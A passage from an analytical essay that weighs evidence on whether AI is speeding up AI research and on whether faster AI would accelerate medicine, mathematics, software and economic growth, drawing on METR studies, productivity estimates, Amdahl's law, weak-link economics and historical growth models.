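None of these tests compares people working with AI to similar people working without it. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do by themselves, ran a trial of this kind in early 2025, in which open-source developers could use AI on a randomly chosen set of their programming tasks. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reports that the developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower on average.

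Kwa attributes this partly to inexperience with the tools. The models in the trial were also much weaker than today's, so its results no longer show how much AI slows developers down or speeds them up. The trial is still good evidence that people can be wrong about whether AI helps them.

METR could not repeat the trial with newer models because by then developers too strongly preferred to work with AI. Kwa infers from this that the benefit has become large. This is plausible but uncertain, since developers in the first trial also believed that AI was helping them. A trial that does go ahead will underestimate the benefit if the developers who benefit most are the most likely to drop out when they have to work without AI.

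Researchers have therefore resorted to surveys. METR surveyed 349 technical workers about the AI tools of early 2026, and the median answers implied that the tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts the effect is that large. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

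METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside assessment of one of Anthropic's risk reports, points out that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them now. The review also criticises Anthropic's argument for missing the possibility that AI research speeds up substantially before AI can do all of it. A company that waits for full automation may therefore notice an acceleration too late.

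### From more code to faster research

Code output is easier to measure than time saved. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa calculated what this increase would imply if the extra code were as good as the old code.

He assumes that a researcher's output is *C*^β × *N*^(1−β), where *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is one half and AI doesn't help with the other work, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output.

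The formula assumes a particular relation between code and other work, but the result hardly changes under others. If code is of little use without more of everything else, researchers would spend less time coding and more on other work. To merge eight times as much code, they would have to write it about 23 times as fast, and their output would be 2.75 times as high. If code can replace other work fairly easily, they would spend 83 per cent of their time coding and write code only 4.8 times as fast, and their output would be 2.91 times as high. When code is a poorer substitute for other work, coding must have sped up more, but a given speedup raises output less. These two effects cancel almost exactly when the amount of code has risen about 7.4 times, so the result is stable partly because that happens to be close to eight.

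A company's progress also depends on compute. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of research is proportional to the researchers' output raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by compute to the power 0.45. With compute held fixed, 2.8 times the output makes research only about 1.8 times as fast. The last column of the table shows the results of this formula for Kwa's other cases.

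| Assumption about the extra code | Output per researcher | Pace of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| It is as useful as the old code | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| AI speeds up routine code more than important code | 2.3 to 2.7 times | 1.6 to 1.7 times |
| The same, and AI needs 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job | 1.8 to 2.1 times | 1.4 to 1.5 times |
| Output needed to double the pace | 3.5 times | 2 times |

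The figure of 1.83 is Kwa's rough estimate, with an uncertainty range of 1.22 to 2.57, from METR's 2025 trial, in which developers wrote more lines of code when they could use AI. Researchers may also be producing code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool Kwa's colleague made for diagramming how a project's tasks depend on one another. Such code adds to the line count but may add very little to research. People may also write more code now because it has become fun.

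On the other hand, Kwa's calculation leaves out help with reading, planning and writing. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, output per researcher in the first row would rise from 2.8 to 3.2 times. His central guess for the effect of coding agents is about 2.5 times, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. How much higher output per researcher speeds up research is even less certain. If experiments limit progress as strictly as in the less favourable of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, making researchers more productive would hardly speed it up.

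Anthropic's assessments fit these estimates. In the system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that its acceleration from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the pace of progress and came mostly from engineering rather than research judgement. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 again reported no sustained doubling. Outsiders can't check the April estimate because Anthropic hasn't published its method, but even the most favourable row of Kwa's table gives a speed-up of 1.8 times, which is also less than double.

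The companies have also noticed that when AI speeds up some tasks, others become the bottleneck. Anthropic now produces so much code that human review has begun to cause delays. It has added an automated reviewer that, by the company's own analysis, would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had much more compute, so OpenAI can't credit the increase to the agents alone.

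### Whether the pace is itself rising

One of the best-known measures of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR collects software and research tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and records which of them a model can complete. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon fails at half of the tasks that would take a person 12 hours, but it may finish the others much sooner than a person would.

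Anthropic writes that the horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four, which would make progress on this measure 1.75 times as fast as before. Taken alone, however, Anthropic's own three examples show progress slowing down. Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had one of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours a year after that. The horizon therefore doubled every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. The estimate of a change from seven months to four relies on many more models, but it can still shift depending on which models are included and when the faster trend supposedly starts.

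The newest values are the least reliable. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Its current collection has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models, so results on a handful of them can move the estimate by many hours. METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least" 16 hours and considers measurements above that level unreliable with its current tasks. An acceleration or a slowdown since the spring of 2026 might therefore not show up in the measure.

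Even if AI progress is accelerating, the cause may not be AI doing research. In May 2026, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, because Mythos Preview was only one data point and Anthropic might have built it with an unusually large increase in compute that it could not sustain. Kwa assumes that compute is tripling every year. Under Greenblatt's formula, this multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year even if AI contributes nothing to the research.

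In the autumn of 2026, METR examined Anthropic's progress using non-public data. According to its report, as quoted by Noahpinion, METR is confident that the acceleration in late 2025 did not come from faster growth in training compute. It puts AI's share of the current acceleration at "perhaps ≈80%". This is the best evidence so far that AI has sped up AI research, because METR is independent of Anthropic and addressed the main rival explanation. But the 80 per cent is a guess, and METR measured progress with Anthropic's own capability index instead of the better-known public one.

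According to Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, Anthropic has since acknowledged that its current pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025. Woodhouse, who made a video on the subject for a campaign group, says this largely meets Anthropic's own definition of recursive self-improvement. It does not meet the definition in *When AI builds itself*, which requires a system that can design and develop its successor entirely on its own. AI also might not have caused all of the increase. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has made research about 1.8 times as fast. That matches Kwa's most favourable case, but the match is weak evidence because the 80 per cent is a guess and the doubling is a second-hand report.

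Many forecasters moved their predictions to earlier dates after METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, TheZvi says he thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility, and asks why anyone needed METR to confirm what the companies had been saying for months. He warns that past data are noisy and that small differences in the rate of acceleration lead to very different forecasts. A few points on a company's internal chart are weak evidence for choosing between those forecasts.

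A doubled pace would also not settle whether AI progress can become self-sustaining. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If each improvement in a self-sustaining loop leads to another of the same size, a loop one fifth as strong would yield a total of only 1.25 times the first improvement (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on), and a loop one tenth as strong would yield 1.11 times.

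Naam's estimate describes the loop as it was in September 2026, when people still made most of the important decisions. The loop could strengthen quickly if AI took over those decisions, and Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He saw no sign at the time that AI progress was accelerating, but METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, did. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are in between: according to Noahpinion, they find that progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

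AI companies could test whether the loop is closing by keeping the number of researchers and the amount of compute fixed and timing each doubling of their software's efficiency. Randomly assigning teams to use either the newest model or the previous one would show how much of any change was due to better AI. Suppose the teams with the newest model took ten months to double efficiency. If the next two doublings, each with a newer model but the same team size and compute, took eight months and then about six and a half, AI would be improving faster than the research was getting harder. If they took eight months and then nine, the boost from AI would already be wearing off.

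## From better AI to faster technology

Even if AI research went through a full feedback loop, the immediate result would only be better AI. Step 6 of the argument is that better AI speeds up medicine, energy, materials and the rest of technology. This follows only if a shortage of intelligence limits these fields more than a shortage of experimental results, patients, machines or permission.

### The case that intelligence is the limit

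In his 1965 paper, I. J. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. But such a machine could take over inventing from people without making technology advance any faster, if every later invention still had to go through slow tests.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. The AI has no body, but it can control laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run. Amodei guesses that it would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He expects this progress to eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease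 and perhaps double the human lifespan.

Amodei's main reason is his estimate that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, has been known since the 1980s, but biologists took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Amodei concludes that having many more talented researchers could increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold.

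The history of CRISPR supports him only partly. Biologists first suspected in 2005 that it was a defence against viruses, when three groups matched parts of it to virus DNA in public databases. Laboratories had to fill those databases before anyone could find the matches. A cleverer biologist might have saved some of the 25 years, but probably not all. After CRISPR was first demonstrated as an editing tool in 2012, it took another eleven years before a treatment based on it was approved.

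In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) extend the claim to technology as a whole, and think AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. By their estimate, human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while the amount of research AI systems could do grows about 25-fold a year. They calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate each other's work. Even in their conservative scenario, where the largest training runs have stopped growing and there is no feedback loop in software, AI's research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches humanity's, which makes it about ten million times as large after ten years.

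This is far more than 600 times, so the estimate could be wrong by a large factor without changing the conclusion. However, the calculation starts by assuming that research consists of thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this and allow for experiments and equipment by raising the required increase in effort to 10,000 times.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its marginal return. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes applying this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He lists five things that can limit how much or how quickly it helps.

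- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments can't start until an earlier one has finished.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
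- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments slow down technologies that work. Amodei's examples include nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back severely at first, and less as AI finds ways around them. For example, it might develop tests on cells that replace experiments on live animals. Only the physical laws are absolute. He is open to the possibility of a thousand years' biological progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of a hundred years' progress in one, because researchers have to repeat some experiments and redesign some equipment several times.

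He therefore rejects what he calls "the Singularity", in which AI transforms the world within seconds or days. This is only the fastest version of the idea, and a century of medical progress in a decade could still break the continuity of human history.

### The arithmetic of slow steps

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. The formula now named after him applies to any process with a fast part and a slow part:

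total speed-up = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the time that AI can speed up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a ten-year project consists of four years of thinking and six years of trials. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the thinking takes 0.4 years and the project takes 6.4, which is 1.56 times as fast overall. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would still take six years, which is 1.67 times as fast.

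| Share of the time that AI can speed up | That part 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 70% | 2.7 times | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

As with AI research, a speed-up of more than ten times requires the slow part to take less than a tenth of the original time. Few physical technologies seem close to this. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Karthik Duraisamy (2025) guesses that AI could address about 30 per cent of what holds back aviation. Airlines would also have to retrain pilots and replace fleets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Perfect AI would then speed up progress about 1.4 times. He adds that even this speed-up would transform the industry.

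According to OpenAI, a new drug takes 12 to 15 years from research to approval, and the median time in clinical development is 8.3 years. If AI made everything before clinical development instant, the whole process would be about 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast. Trials have also been getting longer, from an average of 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018.

The formula describes one project from start to finish, but a field can also advance by running more projects at once. If AI supplies ten times as many good drug candidates and somebody pays for ten times as many trials, ten times as many drugs will eventually reach patients each year, even if each drug takes as long to develop as before. Amodei relies on this because he thinks many of the major discoveries in biology don't depend on one another.

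Running projects in parallel doesn't help when each one builds on the results of the last. Ten such projects take a century at ten years each. At 6.4 years each, they would take 64 years. To fit them into a decade, researchers would have to finish each one in a year, including the trials.

The formula also shows a problem with how MacAskill and Moorhouse account for experiments. They assume that slow experiments increase the amount of thinking required, but in the ten-year project even unlimited thinking saves only four years. Multiplying research effort by ten million would save hardly more time than multiplying it by a thousand. Their assumption makes sense only if extra thinking can replace or shorten the experiments.

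### Weak links

Economists call this same problem "weak links." In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix (a table of numbers) extremely fast, while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the tasks that make up the economy is below 1. Total output then stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite, just as a fixed supply of compute can cap the benefit of extra AI researchers.

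In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones applies this reasoning to a laboratory with a fixed budget. He assumes that machines account for a third of its spending and that σ is 0.5. The table shows how much faster the laboratory could make progress if machines became infinitely good at every task they do.

| Share of today's human research tasks that machines take over | Maximum speed-up |
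|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

The range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them. With these assumptions, progress can become ten times as fast only if machines take over slightly more than half the work human researchers do now. The limits are tighter if AI cannot replace equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators. If it could perform only half the tasks machines do today, the maximum in the first row would fall from 2.25 to 1.44.

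If a third of the work became instantaneous, Amdahl's formula would give a speed-up of 1.5, whereas Benjamin Jones gets 2.25, which is 1.5 squared. Jones assumes that the laboratory spends the money it saves on more people for the remaining tasks, which makes those tasks go faster too. This is realistic when a laboratory is short of skilled staff, but not when the staff are waiting for something to happen. To reach a speed-up of 225 times, the remaining tasks would have to go 15 times as fast, but having 15 times as many people run a trial that follows patients for five years would not finish it in four months.

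The evidence that σ is low in research is suggestive but indirect. Benjamin Jones cites a 2019 study in which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor compared teams in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found that tasks were complements in every field, and their estimate for the median field corresponds to a σ of about 0.5. But they studied combinations of people, so the result for people and machines could be different. Jones also points out that a computer takes a minute to do calculations that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly as much.

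Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines across the US private business sector had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, 87 per cent of the sector's productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Their numbers are preliminary, and they identified which tasks had been automated by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". The result is still consistent with Benjamin Jones's view that machines have to spread to more tasks to have a large effect.

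In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously economists take weak links. Both groups could accept the equations, but they disagree about which tasks will still be slow once AI has had time to work on them.

### Getting around the slow steps

The best reply to the weak-links argument is that a slow step need not stay slow. The Human Genome Project took 13 years to produce the first nearly complete human genome sequence, and machines can now sequence a person's genome in about a day. Engineers had to replace the sequencing method to achieve this, because better use of the old machines would not have been enough.

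MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several ways AI could do something similar. It could reuse existing data, simulate experiments in fields such as materials science, or spend the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the most informative experiments. People could run many more experiments under its direction, and robots could later take over this work. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts that after 2030 the remaining weak links will mostly be things like energy rather than human labour. Growth would then still depend on how fast people or robots could build power stations.

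OpenAI notes that DNA sequencing has improved a billionfold, and one method of making new chemical compounds 800-fold, but the output of new treatments has not kept pace. Redesigning a single step in developing treatments can still help, but AI would have to redesign many steps to speed up medicine tenfold.

Some steps are particularly hard to replace. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* explains that researchers still need living animals to see how several organ systems work together in a disease. A robot could handle the animals, but the tumours would still take just as long to grow. Ran Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists slow steps that have little to do with biology, such as legal agreements between universities, approval to use protected genetic data, visas, hiring and peer review. Faster administration could shorten many of them, but universities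 and governments would have to agree to it.

### How fast a trial can go

Clinical trials are the biggest challenge to Amodei's forecast. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the first mRNA COVID-19 vaccines within about nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. He expects a really effective drug could go through the whole process in about a year, so a few rounds of trial and error would fit into a decade.

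The statistics partly support this, since a much better drug could make a trial much smaller or shorter. To detect a drug's effect with the usual degree of certainty, a trial has to run until roughly 42/(ln *h*)² patients have had the event the drug is meant to prevent, such as a heart attack, where *h* is the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it. If a drug cuts the risk by a fifth, the trial needs about 840 events. If it halves the risk, the trial needs about 87.

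But Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replies that a trial's chance of success is separate from its speed. For osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, tests in rats are unusually good at predicting which drugs will work in people, and 83.7 per cent of the large final trials succeed, compared with 57.8 per cent for all diseases. These trials still follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, because fractures are rare and researchers must wait for enough of them. Only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development.

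This is strong evidence that better predictions alone don't make trials fast. It is weaker evidence about drugs with very large effects, since a drug can be almost certain to work and still be only slightly better than existing treatments. The COVID-19 vaccines had large effects, but their trials also benefited from how many people were catching the disease, an advantage that trials of osteoporosis drugs lack. Testing for safety also takes time and people. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand, researchers have to treat about 3,000 patients. Treatments for ageing are even harder to test, because showing that one doubles the human lifespan requires waiting decades or finding an early sign that reliably predicts it.

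Such early signs, called surrogate endpoints, are a possible way around the delay. For osteoporosis, researchers could measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures. AI could help find these measures, but regulators have to accept them. Teslo reports that getting bone density accepted took 12 years, and she blames scattered data, weak incentives and a slow approval process rather than a lack of scientific ability. She notes that Australia lets most early trials start after an ethics committee approves them, without separate permission from the drug regulator. People in the industry told her that trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States.

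Teslo co-founded a project that campaigns for faster trials, so she has a reason to emphasise regulation. Her argument also suggests that the limit on medicine is partly a political choice. Legislators could remove some of the delay now, with or without AI, but until they do, even perfect drugs designed by AI would be subject to it.

AI systems for drug development also need trials for training. Most of them learn from animals and from cells in dishes, which are imperfect guides to the human body, so they need more human data to predict what a drug will do in people. This creates a second feedback loop, in which better trials improve the AI, which then improves the next drugs, but the speed of the trials limits how fast this can happen.

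### Mathematics

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that slow fields need not hold back overall progress, because it is an average across fields. They write that a century of progress could happen in a decade even if medicine and particle physics stood still, as long as mathematics, computer science and similar fields advanced fast enough. This is true if we count discoveries. But most technologies combine several kinds of knowledge, so slow fields matter more than they would in an average. A hospital, for example, would gain little from a century of progress in mathematics alone.

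Mathematics depends on the physical world less than any other field, and AI's progress there has been the fastest. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch introduced the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best AI model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. The scores are not exactly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected many errors and reduced the level from 50 problems to 43, but the corrections can't plausibly explain such a large rise.

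Unlike these problems, research problems have no known answers. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

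A proof in Lean is much stronger evidence than a company's word, but it establishes only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Mathematicians still have to check that the statement matches the claim in the manuscript, and judge whether the result is new and worth knowing. If each manuscript took one mathematician two weeks, all 722 would take about 28 years of work. Many people can share that work, but thinking is already fast enough here that checking is the slow step. It is too early to know how many of the results will hold up, and most would take a long time to affect technology, if they ever did.

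### Biology

The most successful use of AI in biology so far is predicting protein structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that scientists have used AlphaFold to predict more than 200 million structures, which might have taken millions of years of researchers' time with experimental methods. But Google DeepMind could train AlphaFold only because laboratories had spent about fifty years working out some 170,000 structures by experiment. Few other questions in biology have so much reliable data to learn from. Benjamin Jones adds that predicting a structure is only one of many tasks in developing a drug, so a huge gain there has done little by itself to speed up drug development.

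Results from drug trials point the same way. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reported that 80 to 90 per cent of the drug candidates discovered with AI had succeeded in phase I trials, which mainly test safety, well above the usual rate. In phase II, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 per cent succeeded, much the same as for other drugs. There were very few phase II trials, so the true rate could be higher or lower. But the pattern makes sense if AI has become good at designing molecules and still lacks enough information about what causes diseases.

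People can also easily give AI too much credit. Transformer points out that Moderna used machine learning to develop its cancer vaccine, which some people in the technology industry have taken as proof that AI now discovers cancer vaccines. But large biomedical studies use fairly simple machine learning almost everywhere, and the vaccine's first trials began in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

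A similar dispute followed in September 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (*The New York Times*, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). If so, Claude may have contributed an important idea, but the case can't show how quickly AI would have found the system without the group's laboratory work.

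### Software

Software development also needs very little from the physical world, so it should be one of the easiest fields to speed up. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier, when the tools were less widespread. The table shows output after developers had adopted all three kinds of tool in the study: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

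| What the researchers counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the people who still have to review code and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between AI's work and the human work that follows it, even lower than Benjamin Jones's figure for research. If the two started with equal weight at one stage of production, unlimited AI output would raise that stage's output by only about 26 per cent.

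The study was not a randomised trial, but the researchers took several precautions, such as applying the same method to coding tools that don't use AI to see whether it would produce false effects. They could not measure the quality of the software directly, and they missed most of the software that companies write for their own use. A release may contain more improvements than it used to, in which case the 30 per cent would understate the gain.

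The result shows that a field can have slow steps even with no cells to grow or factories to build. In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an app does what its users want. If AI became reliable enough to review its own code, the gap could close quickly, because software has no equivalent of a five-year trial.

Even then, people would have to use the software. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. In most of them, the number of new apps had risen since the middle of 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. A larger share of new apps also failed to reach even a modest audience. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need more time to find them and change their habits.

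## From faster technology to a transformed civilisation

Step 7 of the argument, that faster technology transforms civilisation within years or decades, could fail because inventions change a society only when people use them, and people can also decide to slow them down. In most of the app stores that Demirer and colleagues studied, for example, developers released more new apps, but people didn't use new apps any more than before.

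### What counts as transformed

Economists who study this step usually measure the change by world output, the value of everything people produce in a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls growth "explosive" if world output rises by more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times the average rate since 1900. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, also require output to be 30 per cent higher than in any earlier year, so a recovery from a disaster doesn't count.

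| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after 10 years | Output after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times | 11 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | about 700 times |

The nearest example in a large economy is China. According to Davidson, it grew by an average of 9.5 per cent a year between 1979 and 2018. At that rate, its output rose about 34-fold in 39 years. At 30 per cent a year, the world economy would grow that much in less than 14 years.

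Economic output is an imperfect measure of transformation. A cheap pill that prevented Alzheimer's disease would change millions of lives but might hardly raise output, while a data-centre building boom could raise it a great deal before most people noticed any difference. Still, anyone who expects AI to transform medicine, energy and industry within a few years should also expect output to grow much faster than it does now.

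### The historical record

Growth in world output has sped up before. According to the figures Davidson uses, output first grew by more than 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BCE, by more than 0.3 per cent around 1400, and by more than 3 per cent shortly after 1900. The first of these tenfold increases took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the pattern continued, growth would reach 30 per cent a year within a few decades.

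In the richest countries, by contrast, income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for the past 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. Davidson would rely on this steadier, better-documented trend to forecast the near future, and give more weight to the long record for forecasts further ahead.

Kremer, who attributed the long acceleration to the growing number of people with ideas, tested his theory on five regions that had been isolated from one another for thousands of years. According to Davidson, the regions' ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so a perfect match by chance is unlikely, but both rankings could share another cause. Eurasia, for example, had more domesticable plants and animals than Australia, which might explain both its larger population and its better technology.

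Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described the same history as three separate periods of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Growth in each period was about a hundred times faster than in the one before. He wrote that this "weakly suggests" a new mode could appear within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days. A hundredth of today's 23-year doubling time would be about 12 weeks. The evidence is weak because three periods provide only two transitions.

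*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) fits a statistical model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The model allows the growth rate to rise as the economy gets larger, and it includes random shocks such as plagues and wars. When Roodman ran it forward from 2019, the median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a margin of 16 years either way.

The same model has flaws that make that date unreliable. When started from 10,000 BCE, it gives a median year of 1527 for the explosion. It also fits the last two centuries badly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than the model predicted from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier. The oldest figures are little more than informed guesses. The one for 10,000 BCE is an estimate of four million people multiplied by $400 a year, the amount a person was thought to need to survive.

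The surprisingly fast growth of the nineteenth century supports economists who think that the industrial revolution was a single jump with its own causes, rather than part of a smooth curve. If they are right, the record shows that growth can jump, but we can't use it to predict whether or when growth will jump again. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, contrasts his fit with the reasonable expectation that growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less, as population levels off and poorer countries catch up. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, but doesn't claim that the fit is right and the expectation wrong.

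### Friday, 13 November 2026

The date given in one such forecast has already arrived. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Most animals compete for food and space, so their populations grow more slowly as they get more crowded. The researchers suggested that humans are different because they can communicate, so a larger population can cooperate more effectively against nature and grow faster.

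Their best fit was

*N* = 179 billion/(2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The exponent is almost exactly 1, so this is hyperbolic growth, in which every doubling takes half of the time that remains. The date 2026.87 is 13 November 2026, a Friday, and the margin of error was five and a half years. Roodman thinks the choice of a Friday the 13th shows that they were partly joking. They insisted that nobody would go hungry, because technology had always kept up with population. Instead, their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death".

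The formula fitted the past very well, with a typical error of about 7 per cent, and kept working for some time. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the formula's forecasts for the 1970s and 1980s were closer than those of many demographers. The table compares its results with rounded estimates of the real population.

| Start of year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
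| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

The predicted day passed without incident, according to UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). By Roodman's figures, population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved. Von Foerster's formula overtook the real population only around 1993, so it still looked accurate for about 25 years after the process behind it had changed. The latest United Nations projection has the population peaking at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026).

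The trend broke because people chose to have fewer children as they grew richer and more of their children survived, not because of hunger or lack of space. Von Foerster and his colleagues had wanted governments to halve the birth rate, perhaps by taxing large families. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, mostly because of families' own decisions.

Davidson dates the start of this change in the richer countries to about 1880. Until then, more output had led to more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Afterwards, more output made people richer instead of increasing their number, and growth per person in the leading economies stopped accelerating. This explanation fits the timing, but Davidson accepts that growth might have levelled off for another reason, such as a sharper rise in the difficulty of finding new ideas.

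### Machines in place of children

Advanced AI could repair the broken part of the loop. People tend to have fewer children as they get richer, but a company that gets richer can buy more machines. If AI systems could do all the work that people do, more output would again lead to more workers and more ideas.

Erdil and Besiroglu show what this requires. Let *Y* be output, *A* the level of technology, and *K* the stock of everything that people can add to by investing, such as buildings and computers. Then

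*Y* = *A* · *K*^*a*

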